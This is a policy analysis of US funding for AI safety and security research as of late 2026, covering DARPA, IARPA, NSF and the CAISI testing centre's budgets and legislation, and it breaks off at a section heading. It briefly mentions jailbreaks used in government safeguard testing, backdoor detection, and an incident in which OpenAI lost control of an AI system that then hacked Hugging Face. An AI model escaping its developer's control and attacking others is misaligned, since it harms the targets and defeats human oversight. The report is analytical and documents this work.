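The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gives a figure of $40 million for AI Forge in a press release about an agreement with NSF. The release appears in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*. Its passage on AI Forge gives neither the number of years the money covers nor the agency that will pay it. At $1.5 million each, $40 million would pay for about 26 projects, excluding computing and administrative costs. It is also twice the planned budget of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems.

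The agreement is only a framework for cooperation, and the money will not be secure until an agency obligates it. The current stopgap funding law bans new projects, but the ban probably does not apply to AI Forge because DARPA was already working on it in FY2026. Uncertainty about the full-year budget could still delay later competitions.

### Other defence programmes on reliable and secure AI

DARPA's research on attacks against AI goes beyond its Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception programme. According to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks on AI in the laboratory, where they fully control the data. An enemy would rarely have that much control, so laboratory results may not reflect the risk to a drone in the field.

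In March 2025 DARPA announced SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), which aims to set up a red team for military AI. The team would test autonomous aircraft and ground systems that could enter service within one to three years, according to ExecutiveGov's *DARPA Announces Securing AI for Battlefield Effective Robustness Program*. BAE Systems won a $3.9 million contract under SABER, Military & Aerospace Electronics reports in *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). The whole programme probably costs more than this one contract.

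CLARA, another DARPA programme, tries to make AI more dependable by changing how engineers build it. Daigle (2026), in *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program*, reports that DARPA invited proposals in February 2026. According to DARPA, developers currently attach separate logical reasoning software to a language model or similar system, which leaves the combination with weak safeguards. CLARA would integrate the two closely, so that the system keeps the speed and flexibility of machine learning while people can check its conclusions through logical proofs.

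The Defense Department is also funding a university project with a similar idea. *UMD Researcher Helps Lay the Mathematical Foundation* (Ventsias, 2026) describes a five-year, $7.5 million award to a Rutgers-led team, including up to $1.4 million for the University of Maryland. The team wants to combine learning from data with rule-based reasoning, and plans to test its software on autonomous systems and emergency response. The award is five times the maximum for a single project under Safe Learning-Enabled Systems or in AI Forge's first competition.

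IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research funder, has concentrated on security. Its TrojAI programme paid for methods of detecting backdoors, which make a model misbehave when its input contains a trigger chosen by an attacker. GovSignals also lists IARPA among the government sponsors of AI Forge.

These programmes will do more for AI safety outside the armed forces if their results are public and apply to civilian systems. The Rutgers-led team plans to release open-source software, and AI Forge expects projects to use permissive open-source licences. SABER's findings may be less useful to others, because the military has good reason to keep weaknesses in its equipment secret. CLARA and the Rutgers project could lead to systems that are easier to check, but they would probably do less for the safety of today's language models, which are not built around logical proofs.

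### Stalled NSF grants and political review

NSF probably funds most of its safety research through general competitions, so a slowdown across the agency could affect more researchers than ending a single programme would.

In July 2026, members of the House Science Committee asked Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, about nearly $1 billion in NSF grants that had not gone out and about "very large discrepancies" between the agency's planned spending and actual allocations for the year. According to Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, Kratsios said he was not aware of the details and that NSF had to be "more deliberative" about what it funds.

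The stalled grants were worth roughly 11% of NSF's annual budget. Scientific American gives no breakdown by subject, so the effect on AI safety is a guess. If the delays affected every field equally, about $100 million of AI research would have been delayed. The Federation of American Scientists' old percentages would put about $8 million of that in robustness and interpretability, which is about as much as NSF planned to spend on Safe Learning-Enabled Systems in a year.

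Kratsios's answer suggests that NSF was deliberately reviewing grants more closely. NSF's loss of staff in 2025 may also have contributed. The cause matters to safety researchers because a staff shortage would slow work on every subject, while closer review could fall most heavily on subjects the administration dislikes.

NSF can normally award FY2026 research funds until the end of September 2027, so a delayed grant may still be awarded. But few universities can keep a junior researcher's job open for a year without funding, and a study of current AI models may be out of date by the time the money arrives.

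At the same hearing, Kratsios said that NSF, NASA and other agencies would provide $5 billion for AI in science. The money is for the Genesis Mission, an innovation programme that promotes AI in scientific research. In the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026), NSF's acting director, Brian Stone, said that the agency would "continue advancing AI for science". If NSF pays its share out of its existing budget, it will have less for other research, including work on AI safety.

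The White House budget office, OMB, has proposed a rule under which political appointees would decide who gets federal research grants, instead of peer reviewers, according to Scientific American. At NSF, where agency staff now have the final say, an appointee could turn down a proposal that both reviewers and staff had supported.

Kratsios defended the change as a response to a "real decline" in grants that pursue groundbreaking or unconventional ideas, and said that NSF awards would still depend on merit. Thousands of scientists, including several Nobel laureates, have criticised the rule as damaging to American science.

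It is reasonable to worry that reviewers are too cautious, since they have limited money to recommend and can easily prefer a solid proposal to a strange one. But political appointees are an odd remedy, because most lack the technical knowledge to tell a promising strange idea from a bad one. DARPA leaves such choices to technical managers, which is a better-tested way to fund risky work.

The rule might do little harm to some safety research in the short term. The administration's AI plan supports interpretability, control and robustness, so its appointees would have little reason to block projects on them. Research on fairness seems more likely to be blocked. In the longer term, researchers in all of these areas would have to consider whether the next administration's appointees would support their subject, and some would probably choose a politically safer one.

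## Did the executive orders and AI plans of 2023 to 2025 change budgets?

The executive orders and AI plans of 2023 to 2025 changed CAISI's work much more than its budget. Congress gave the centre $10 million for each of FY2024, FY2025 and FY2026, under two presidents with opposed AI policies. In that time the centre acquired a new name, a focus on China and national security, and more tasks. The clearest effect on budgets was the first $10 million. The centre grew out of President Biden's executive order of October 2023, and Congress would probably not have provided that money without the order.

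CAISI's funding is a good test of whether these policies changed budgets because Congress specifies an amount for it, which it rarely does for AI safety work. The centre's budget is also small by federal standards, so a serious political push to expand it should quickly increase that budget.

### The executive order of October 2023

In the order, President Biden told NIST to write guidelines for developing AI safely and create benchmarks for capabilities that could cause harm. He also used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defence, to make AI companies share their test results with the government. Most of the other measures were instructions to agencies to build up their expertise in AI, according to Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025).

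The Commerce Department announced the AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, on 1 November 2023, a month after FY2024 began. President Biden had sent Congress his FY2024 budget request in spring 2023, too early to include money for the institute. The institute had no appropriation of its own for about four months, until Congress included $10 million for it in the FY2024 budget it passed in March 2024.

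Congress was making modest cuts that year to the total budgets of both NIST and the Commerce Department, as MeriTalk's *Commerce, NIST Seeing Haircuts in FY2024 Spending Bill* reported. Some of the $10 million may therefore have come out of NIST's other work.

The institute spent its first year setting up tests of new American models. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major models before and after release. In November it published an evaluation of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, covering biology, cyberattacks, software development and the model's safeguards. The testers used publicly available jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to ignore its restrictions) to obtain answers that the safeguards should have prevented. A similar evaluation of OpenAI's o1 followed in December. The institute also formed a consortium of more than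 280 organisations, and NIST drafted guidelines on the misuse of powerful models.

In his only budget request after signing the order, President Biden asked for new money for the Commerce Department to carry it out in FY2025, including at the institute. Congress neither clearly approved nor clearly rejected the request, because it funded FY2025 through a full-year continuing resolution.

### The revocation of January 2025

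President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. On his third day back in office, he gave officials 180 days to review everything agencies had done under it and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of American dominance in AI. The revocation gave agencies no new safety tasks. It took no money from the institute, because a president can't cancel an appropriation by executive order.

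The institute was still vulnerable because no law established it, and Brookings described it in March 2025 as existing "on a temporary basis". That month, it received another $10 million under the continuing resolution, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, which gives the same amount for all three years.

The FY2025 sum is the hardest of the three to check, partly because Congress wrote no new instructions for the institute that year. The law required agencies to submit spending plans, but the Commerce Department failed to provide a substantive one, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2026* (2025).

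NIST also left a quarter of its AI money unspent in FY2025. It had $51.0 million for AI and obligated $38.2 million, according to its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*. It could carry the rest into FY2026. NIST had 81 AI positions but staff equivalent to only 67 full-time jobs. A shortage of staff or delays in signing contracts probably limited NIST's AI work as a whole more that year than the size of the appropriation did. NIST doesn't give separate figures for CAISI, so the centre may have spent its full share.

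In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it a stronger focus on national security and foreign AI. The administration's first full budget request came out the same month. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) lists no increase for any programme. It proposes cutting the agency's laboratory programmes by 17% and removing 556 positions, partly so that NIST can concentrate on priorities such as AI. Its description of NIST's AI work covers measurement, standards and "U.S. dominance in AI technologies", but does not mention safety.

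### The AI Action Plan of July 2025

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan gave CAISI far more to do. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, sorts the plan's tasks and those Lutnick had announced in June into four groups: bringing experts on the most advanced AI into government, developing tests and standards, monitoring AI progress at home and abroad, and sharing CAISI's findings with industry and other governments.

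Several of the tasks are clearly safety or security research. For example, CAISI is supposed to look for backdoors in foreign models, work with DARPA on interpretability, control and robustness (the subjects of AI Forge), and test whether models help people build biological or chemical weapons. Other tasks have more to do with competition, such as measuring how far Chinese developers are behind American ones.

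The plan provided no money, and IFP notes that the plan's recommendations are not legally binding. It also came out too late to affect the FY2026 request. The administration published the first request that could reflect it, for FY2027, in April 2026, nine months after the plan.

In that request, NIST cited the Action Plan and asked for another $16 million for CAISI, which would bring the centre's funding to $27 million. This was the only programme increase in the request, which would cut quantum research by 32% and biotechnology by 35%.

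About $11 million of the $16 million increase would pay for rapid tests of American and foreign systems. The other $5 million would pay for research and published evaluations meant to promote AI that "protects free speech and American values". NIST planned to add 34 positions and publish eight testing reports in FY2027, compared with four without the increase. Only about $3.8 million would go to research contracts and grants, so most of the money would stay inside the government.

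Advocates have also used the plan to argue for more money. In April 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation and 25 other organisations asked House appropriators for larger budgets for NIST and CAISI, and their letter presents the money as a way to carry out the Action Plan (ARI, 2026). An unfunded plan can therefore affect budgets by giving supporters in Congress a reason to spend that the president's own party will find hard to reject. But Congress had not settled the FY2027 budget by early December 2026, so neither the request nor the letter had yet produced any money.

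The table sets out how CAISI's tasks and funding changed over the period.

| Fiscal year | White House policy | Main tasks | President's request | Appropriation for CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Biden's order | Guidelines, benchmarks and tests of new US models | None, because the request came before the institute | $10 million |
| 2025 | Biden's order until January 2025, then its revocation | Tests of US models, with a shift towards national security and foreign AI from June | New money to carry out the order | $10 million, under a full-year continuing resolution |
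| 2026 | AI Action Plan | Comparing Chinese and US models, testing for catastrophic harm, developing standards | No increase for any NIST programme | Up to $10 million |
| 2027 | AI Action Plan | Faster tests of US and foreign models, more published evaluations | $27 million | Undecided in early December 2026 |

Congress has not yet voted on a regular budget in response to a request for money to carry out either president's AI policy. Biden's FY2025 request ended in a continuing resolution, and Trump's FY2027 request is still pending. Of the three budgets, Congress wrote only the one for FY2026 through the normal process. The centre already existed when Trump made his request for that year, and he asked for no increase.

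### "No less than $55 million" and "up to $10 million"

The instructions for FY2026, quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, give NIST "no less than" $55 million for its AI research and measurement work, and "up to" $10 million for CAISI. NIST could follow them by giving CAISI $6 million and spending $49 million on its other AI work, so saying that Congress gave CAISI $10 million that year is slightly exaggerated.

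The $10 million appears to be part of the $55 million rather than an addition to it, since NIST's own budget shows $56 million for AI in FY2026, including CAISI. NITRD's figure of $55.5 million for NIST's AI research in FY2025 is a different count, which includes the AI portion of other programmes.

NIST's AI budget grew from $51 million to $56 million, about 10%, while CAISI's share stayed at $10 million. The whole increase seems to have gone to other AI work at NIST, such as measurement and standards. However, NIST describes CAISI's existing budget as $11 million, without explaining the extra million. It may have rounded up an inflation adjustment or counted some other AI money.

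The final wording combines the House's amount with the Senate's description of the purpose. In July 2025, the Senate committee had proposed $6 million "to advance AI research, standards, and testing". In September, the House Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2026* (2025) proposed up to $10 million for comparing Chinese and American models.

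The Senate's $6 million may have been an increase rather than the 40% cut it appears to be. The committee also proposed keeping NIST's basic AI research at its FY2024 level, which may already have included the institute's original $10 million. If so, the $6 million would have been added to that amount. The committee described the money as a way "to further expand" NIST's work on AI, which fits an increase slightly better than a cut.

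A maximum also makes it harder for NIST to help CAISI from its own budget. IFP estimates that NIST's leaders have considerable discretion over roughly 70% of the agency's main research account, so in principle they could move several million dollars to the centre. But both committees wanted notice before an agency adds more than $500,000 to a programme of CAISI's size. The House committee asked for at least 15 days and the Senate committee for 30. NIST could still move the money, but it would first have to notify the committees that had just set the maximum.

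### Where the $15 million comes from

IFP estimates CAISI's operating budget for FY2026 at about $15 million, made up of a $10 million appropriation and $5 million from a loan. The loan, $10 million in total, came from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund that helps agencies pay for technology projects. IFP spreads it evenly over FY2025 and FY2026.

NIST's budget documents seem to show the same loan. They record transfers for "IT modernization" of $5.7 million in FY2024 and $4.3 million in FY2025, exactly $10 million in total, from the General Services Administration, which runs the fund. The documents do not mention CAISI, so the match is an inference, but a coincidence seems unlikely. The dates also fit better than they first appear to, because NIST shows the $5.7 million as unspent at the end of FY2024, so it would have been available the following year.

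Both figures are therefore right. Congress appropriates $10 million each year, and CAISI could spend roughly $15 million in FY2025 and FY2026 while the loan lasted.

With the loan, CAISI probably had about 50% more to spend in its second and third years than its appropriations alone provided, so its funding was probably not flat. The administration can't take much credit for the extra money, because the loan was awarded before the Action Plan and before the centre was renamed. The loan's original purpose was also narrower, covering tools and practices for testing AI models and for using AI safely in government. Once the loan runs out, an appropriation of $10 million will leave CAISI with about a third less to spend than before.

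### Why the appropriation stayed flat

The full-year continuing resolution explains FY2025 well. It gave NIST's main research account $857.159 million, which is exactly the FY2024 appropriation of $1.08 billion minus $222.841 million for earmarks, the projects that members of Congress direct to named recipients, often in their own states. Because Congress was copying the previous year's budget, CAISI's $10 million is little evidence of what members thought of the centre or of the revocation. The resolution can't explain FY2026, because Congress wrote a new budget for that year and could have chosen any amount.

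At first, spending limits seem to explain FY2026 better. The research account rose to $1.249 billion, but that included $405 million for earmarks. Without them, the account fell by $13 million, or 1.5%. NIST's laboratories had less money overall, so a larger budget for CAISI would have meant deeper cuts elsewhere.

But other subjects received large increases from the same shrinking account. According to NIST's figures, the changes from FY2025 to FY2026 were:

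| NIST programme | FY2025 ($m) | FY2026 ($m) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum science | 62.0 | 90.0 | +45% |
| Biotechnology | 41.1 | 57.4 | +40% |
| AI, including CAISI | 51.0 | 56.0 | +10% |
| Core measurement science and services | 388.8 | 332.0 | −15% |

Quantum science gained $28 million, nearly three times CAISI's entire appropriation, and NIST's accounts included $663 million of earmarks, about 66 times that appropriation. Congress could therefore have doubled CAISI's budget if enough members had wanted to. Spending limits made an increase harder, but they don't explain why AI did so much worse than quantum science and biotechnology.

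CAISI's weak legal standing probably mattered less. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, tried in 2024 to pass a law establishing and funding the institute, and promised in February 2025 to try again. Such a law could protect the centre from closure and make it easier to recruit people who would otherwise worry about job security. But Congress had already funded it without one. The House committee also pointed to existing legal authority for NIST's AI research in the CHIPS and Science Act, so appropriators had no legal reason to withhold money. Congress also funded NSF for years without an authorised total.

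Appropriators probably did not lack interest in AI testing, since they wrote a lot about it. Both committees gave NIST detailed instructions, and the House committee wanted a report within 90 days on the money and staff needed to evaluate Chinese models. Some members may have been open to a larger budget but not known how much CAISI needed. However, the length of the instructions is weak evidence of how much members cared, because they can write instructions without cutting anything else to pay for them.

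A simpler explanation for FY2026 is that nobody with much influence over the budget was pushing for more. The president had requested no increase at NIST, the Senate committee had proposed $6 million, and the House committee had proposed the same $10 million as before. Appropriators usually start from the previous year's figure, and they tend not to change it for a small programme with no powerful supporter. NIST's unspent AI money may also have weakened the case for an increase, although the negotiators may not have had the final figures.

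Inflation also made the flat $10 million appropriation a small cut each year, which the loan more than offset while it lasted. For FY2027, NIST calculated that it would need 1.7% more just to continue its existing AI work.

### The same money for different work

CAISI's work changed more than its funding did. Before the revocation, the institute's main published evaluations were of American models, and it tested whether their safeguards worked. In its instructions for FY2026, the House committee put assessing Chinese AI first. It told NIST to measure the abilities of advanced Chinese models, compare them with American ones, estimate the gap between the two countries, and forecast what Chinese developers could achieve next. It also told NIST to find vulnerabilities in advanced models and assess Chinese attempts to exploit American AI.

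Finding vulnerabilities is safety or security research, but estimating how many months one country is behind another is closer to intelligence work. Such estimates may be worth paying for, and knowing what a foreign model can do helps a government prepare for its misuse, but this work doesn't make any AI system safer. If CAISI spent a third of its staff time on these comparisons, its $10 million would fund about a third less safety research. The actual share is unknown because CAISI's appropriation has no breakdown by task.

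Congress kept more of the 2023 agenda than the White House did. Six months after President Trump revoked Biden's order, the Senate committee used almost exactly the order's wording when it encouraged NIST to continue creating "guidance and benchmarks for evaluating and auditing AI capabilities". The committee also told NIST to prioritize capabilities that could cause "large-scale catastrophic harm", and encouraged the agency to prepare to test the most capable models before release. The Republican-led House committee wanted voluntary standards and testing methods for "AI alignment, safety, and risk mitigation".

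These instructions applied even though the final agreement did not repeat them. Under the statement that accompanied the FY2026 budget, language in the House and Senate reports "carries the same weight" as the statement unless the two conflict (National Academies, *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development; and Interior and Environment Appropriations*). CAISI therefore had to take on both the House's comparisons with China and the Senate's tests for catastrophic harm, with the same appropriation it had received before either chamber issued its instructions.

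A centre in that position has to choose which tasks to do first, and its leaders answer to the Commerce Secretary, so they are likely to start with the tasks he cares about most. The change of mission could therefore have reduced CAISI's safety research even though Congress never removed a safety task or cut the budget.

The NAIRR computing pilot, the other well-known programme to come out of Biden's order, also survived. It received $30 million for FY2026, according to Federal Budget IQ, which is three times CAISI's maximum. An innovation programme may be easier to support because it offers something to universities in almost every state, while few voters will notice the public benefits of CAISI's work. Two programmes are too few to confirm this explanation, but their survival shows that revoking an order does not necessarily end the programmes it started.

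### What three policy moves can show about cause

Three policy moves and three annual budgets are very little evidence. They allow only two year-to-year comparisons, and the appropriation did not change in either. The budget would look the same whether Congress ignored the policies or responded in ways that cancelled out, with the revocation making members less willing to fund the centre and concern about China making them more willing.

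The two presidents may also have disagreed less about CAISI than their speeches suggest. Both administrations wanted government experts to test advanced models for cyber and biological dangers. If they agreed on this, the centre's steady funding is unsurprising, and it is weak evidence of what would happen to a safety programme that only one of them supported.

The new focus on China can't be attributed to the Action Plan alone. The Senate committee had asked for evaluations of foreign models six days before the plan came out. In January 2025, the week President Trump returned to office, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, which appeared to match OpenAI's o1 at a fraction of the cost. Shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, fell 17% in a day. After that, members of Congress might well have told CAISI to study Chinese models under any president.

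The timing is more helpful for the first $10 million. President Biden signed the executive order, the Commerce Department set up the institute within days, and Congress funded it about four months later, before any president had included it in a budget request. Congress might eventually have created a testing centre without the order, as worry about AI grew after the release of ChatGPT, but it seems unlikely that it would have done so by March 2024.

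The evidence that the Action Plan affected the FY2027 request is also fairly good, because NIST cites the plan as the reason for the increase and requested no other increases. IFP says the administration prepared the request before Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI released GPT-5.5, two models whose hacking abilities alarmed officials in 2026. The proposed increase therefore can't have been a reaction to them. But members of Congress will decide on it after seeing those models and the incidents that followed, so even a vote for the full $27 million would be weak evidence that the plan influenced their decision.

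## Did the AI incidents of 2026 bring new money?

By early December, the AI incidents of 2026 had brought no confirmed new appropriation for AI safety research. The most prominent incident, an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on the AI company Hugging Face, led to more public support for CAISI, including from the White House science adviser. But Congress was still giving the centre $10 million a year. CAISI probably had less to spend than before the attack, because the loan that added about $5 million a year to its budget covered only FY2025 and FY2026.

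### The June vote for $20 million a year

On 25 June 2026, almost a month before OpenAI disclosed the attack, the House Science Committee voted unanimously for H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act. The bill would establish CAISI in law and authorise $20 million a year for it from FY2027 to FY2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*. That is double CAISI's FY2026 appropriation but less than the $27 million President Trump had requested for FY2027. The bill only authorises the money, so CAISI would get none of it until appropriators agreed.

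The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the text prepared for the vote, would leave CAISI dependent on companies' cooperation. The centre would test models under voluntary agreements and have no power to regulate developers. Its director could choose whether to publish an evaluation, but would need a company's consent to release anything the company had supplied. The bill would also require a yearly report to Congress on CAISI's budget.

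CAISI's legal basis would expire five years after the bill became law. If the bill became law in December 2026, the legal basis would expire in December 2031, less than three months into the last fiscal year for which the bill authorises money.

Representative Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called $20 million "insufficient" for everything CAISI would have to do. He offered an amendment to authorise $100 million a year, then withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know how much the centre needed. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's top Democrat, said she would have supported the increase.

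A procedural rule may also have prevented a higher amount. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* cites two people familiar with the talks, who said the House Appropriations Committee caps how much such bills can authorise, currently at $20 million. They said the cap blocked larger amendments before anyone formally introduced them, but Roll Call and FedScoop both report that Obernolte offered his and withdrew it. Either way, a cap would help explain why Brian Babin, the Science Committee's chairman, supported a higher amount but didn't want the committee to "undermine future progress on the bill".

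The $100 million figure came from a much larger proposal, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026). This discussion draft, dated 2 June, combined a legal basis for CAISI with rules for the most advanced AI systems. It would also override many state AI laws, and most Democrats thought it went too far. Transformer reports that their opposition all but ended its chances in the current Congress, so the sponsors tried to pass parts of it separately. Larger budgets for CAISI had support in both parties, but the sponsors had attached the biggest increase to this much more divisive draft.

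Even $20 million would be only about a third more than the roughly $15 million CAISI had in FY2026, including the loan. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that the centre could then do its existing work "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more".

### What changed after OpenAI's disclosure

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that it had lost control of an AI system, which then hacked Hugging Face. The next day, Obernolte told a House Science Committee hearing that the attack "underscores the urgency of CAISI's mission" and that the centre would eventually need close to $100 million a year. Kratsios, the White House science adviser, agreed that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop.

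Kratsios's statement helped CAISI but did not change the administration's position, since the president had requested more money for the centre three months earlier. Kratsios said the government struggles to recruit people who can test advanced models because they can earn much more at private companies. He wanted experts to join CAISI for temporary "tours of duty".

H.R. 9363 would help only a little with hiring, by letting the Commerce Department hire up to 15 technical experts outside the usual civil service pay rules. In June, Obernolte proposed an amendment to remove that limit but withdrew it. NIST had unfilled AI positions and unspent AI money in FY2025, so CAISI would probably struggle to spend $100 million well in its first year unless it could recruit much faster.

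The table compares the proposals for CAISI with the money that Congress enacted.

| Date in 2026 | Proposal or law | Annual amount for CAISI | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 January | FY2026 appropriation | up to $10 million | Became law |
| April | President's FY2027 request | $27 million | Undecided in early December |
| 2 June | Obernolte and Trahan's draft bill | $100 million, authorisation only | Stalled |
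| 25 June | H.R. 9363 | $20 million, authorisation only | Passed the committee |
| 25 June | Obernolte's amendment | $100 million, authorisation only | Obernolte withdrew it |
| 2 September | Continuing resolution | about $10 million | Became law, until 11 December |

All the proposed increases in the table came before OpenAI's disclosure, so the attack on Hugging Face can't have caused them. Earlier worries about AI hacking may have influenced the June proposals. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had alarmed officials by then, and Transformer reports that the administration's chaotic response to it started discussions in Congress about a stronger centre. The attack gave supporters a better argument for larger budgets, but the amounts they wanted stayed the same.

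OpenAI also asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. OpenAI, whose agents had just attacked another business, has a clear interest in restoring trust, and voluntary government testing would restrict it less than regulation. Its support is still useful to CAISI, because the centre needs access to the company's unreleased models.

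On 29 September, President Trump and leading AI companies agreed to a voluntary safety accord at the White House. The president asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", and by early November his administration had not explained how it would monitor them. The accord could not give CAISI an appropriation.

The accord could raise or lower later budgets. If the government wants to check whether companies keep their promises, it will need people who can test models, and CAISI already has some. But members of Congress who believe the companies are policing themselves may see less need to pay for government testers.

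### What the House and Senate proposed for FY2027

The House Appropriations Committee approved its FY2027 bill for NIST and NSF on 13 May by 32 votes to 28 (*Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). The bill therefore can't be a response to the Hugging Face attack either.

The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) had more time to react, because it published its draft on 12 November, nearly four months after OpenAI's disclosure. The bill text, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), is labelled a draft "in preparation for markup", the session at which a committee amends and votes on a bill. Its cover is dated June 2026, with the day left blank, so staff had probably started work on it before the attack.

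Neither committee's summary of its bill gives an amount for CAISI, nor do the NIST paragraphs in the House Appropriations Committee's *H.R. 8845* (2026). This is normal because Congress usually puts such amounts in report language, as it did for FY2026. Any FY2027 amount in the committees' reports will remain a proposal until both chambers agree on a bill.

The committees' general statements favour AI research but emphasise competition. The overview in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* supports AI research at NIST and other agencies to make the United States more competitive. The House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill* lists investment in AI under countering China. Both fit the focus on China in the House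 committee's FY2026 instructions.

The total for NIST is also hard to interpret, because it is not comparable with the FY2026 figure. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, a summary from the committee's Republicans, gives NIST $1.1 billion, 40% less than the $1.85 billion for FY2026. But the FY2026 figures in the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) include $663.2 million for earmarks.

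| NIST budget | Total ($m) | Earmarks ($m) | Total without earmarks ($m) | Change from FY2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FY2026 law | 1,847.1 | 663.2 | 1,183.9 | – |
| FY2027 request | 853.9 | 0 | 853.9 | −28% |
| FY2027 House bill | 1,299.8 | 274.6 | 1,025.2 | −13% |
| FY2027 Senate draft | about 1,100 | not in the summary | about 1,100 at most | about −7% or more |

The Senate's $1.1 billion would cut the rest of NIST's budget by about 7% (3% to 11%, allowing for rounding) if it contains no earmarks, and by more if it does. The two chambers could also add more earmarks in a final agreement, which would raise NIST's total by hundreds of millions of dollars without adding any money for AI research.

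The House bill provides much more than the president's request only because it keeps a $175 million programme that helps small manufacturers. The House committee proposed $725.4 million for NIST's research outside earmarks, slightly less than the $729.2 million requested. The House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Summary* puts the cut from FY2026 at $119 million, or about 14%.

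Either chamber could still fund the $16 million increase requested for CAISI. It is only about 2% of the House's research figure, and Congress gave quantum science a larger increase in FY2026. The House committee also proposed another $215 million for the Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls, more than 13 times the increase requested for CAISI.

The request would bring all of NIST's AI work to $73 million but cut funding for quantum science and biotechnology. Members who want to keep those programmes at their current level would have to provide more money than requested or give CAISI a smaller increase.

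### Where appropriations stood in December

Congress had not passed any regular FY2027 spending bill when the fiscal year began on 1 October, according to a Congressional Research Service analysis cited in The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request*. CAISI was therefore still funded under the continuing resolution signed on 2 September.

The resolution became law six weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, so Congress could have made an exception for CAISI. It does not appear to have done so, since ABC News still gave the centre's budget as $10 million a year in November. At that rate, CAISI would get about $2 million for the 72 days the resolution covers.

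By 16 November, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) had published all 12 of its draft bills. But Senator Chris Coons, a senior Democratic appropriator, pointed out that leaders in the two chambers still had to agree on overall spending limits (remarks reported alongside Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF*). Without those limits, the negotiators on each bill do not know how much they can divide, so any amount for CAISI would be provisional.

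If Congress agreed to the extension to 31 March 2027 that the White House wanted, without an exception for CAISI, the centre would have about $5 million for the first half of the fiscal year, compared with about $13.5 million at the requested $27 million a year. Congress could still provide the full $27 million later, but CAISI would then have only six months to recruit people and start the extra work before the next fiscal year.

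An exception in the next stopgap spending bill would be the quickest way to give CAISI more money. Defense Daily lists only military items among the exceptions the White House wants, but it is a military trade paper and would be unlikely to mention a small civilian programme.

H.R. 9363 will lapse if it does not become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Its supporters would then have to introduce it again, and the June vote would not count towards passing it.

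The budget process is slow, so it is too early to conclude that Congress has rejected a larger CAISI. Congress took about four months to provide the centre's first $10 million, and by early December 2026 about the same time had passed since OpenAI's disclosure. But in 2024 Congress was finishing a full-year budget, whereas in 2026 it first extended the old one. The final FY2027 bill, if Congress passes one, will be a better test of the incident's effect.

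### Lost directors and unpublished reports

While members of Congress were calling for a larger CAISI, the centre lost two directors. In April, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Transformer reports that people attributed the decision partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. Chris Fall was leading the centre by July. Burns's successor resigned after a few months, and by November the head of NIST was also acting director of CAISI.

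Frequent leadership changes can delay hiring and new projects even when the budget stays the same. They also make it harder to recruit experts, who would have to accept lower pay without knowing who will lead the centre or what it will work on.

CAISI's work became less visible too. In May, the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about agreements to test models from xAI, Google and Microsoft. In June, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Transformer says the testing continued, citing two people familiar with the centre's work.

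Two months earlier, the administration had asked Congress for money to publish more evaluations. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had ended, according to ABC News.

CAISI could publish its main results while withholding details of a model's weaknesses, which the government may have good reason to keep private because they could help attackers. If nobody outside government can read about its testing, other researchers learn much less from it, and appropriators have less evidence that the centre deserves a larger budget.

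The public has little evidence of what the $10 million buys, even from the companies' own documents. Transformer found that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities discovered by the UK AI Security Institute and none discovered by CAISI. CAISI's tests may still have found problems that it reported privately or in classified form.

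By early November, the administration had renamed the centre again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. H.R. 9363 would give the centre a fourth name since 2023, the Center for AI Security and Innovation, but neither name change would provide money.

### Closer to the White House

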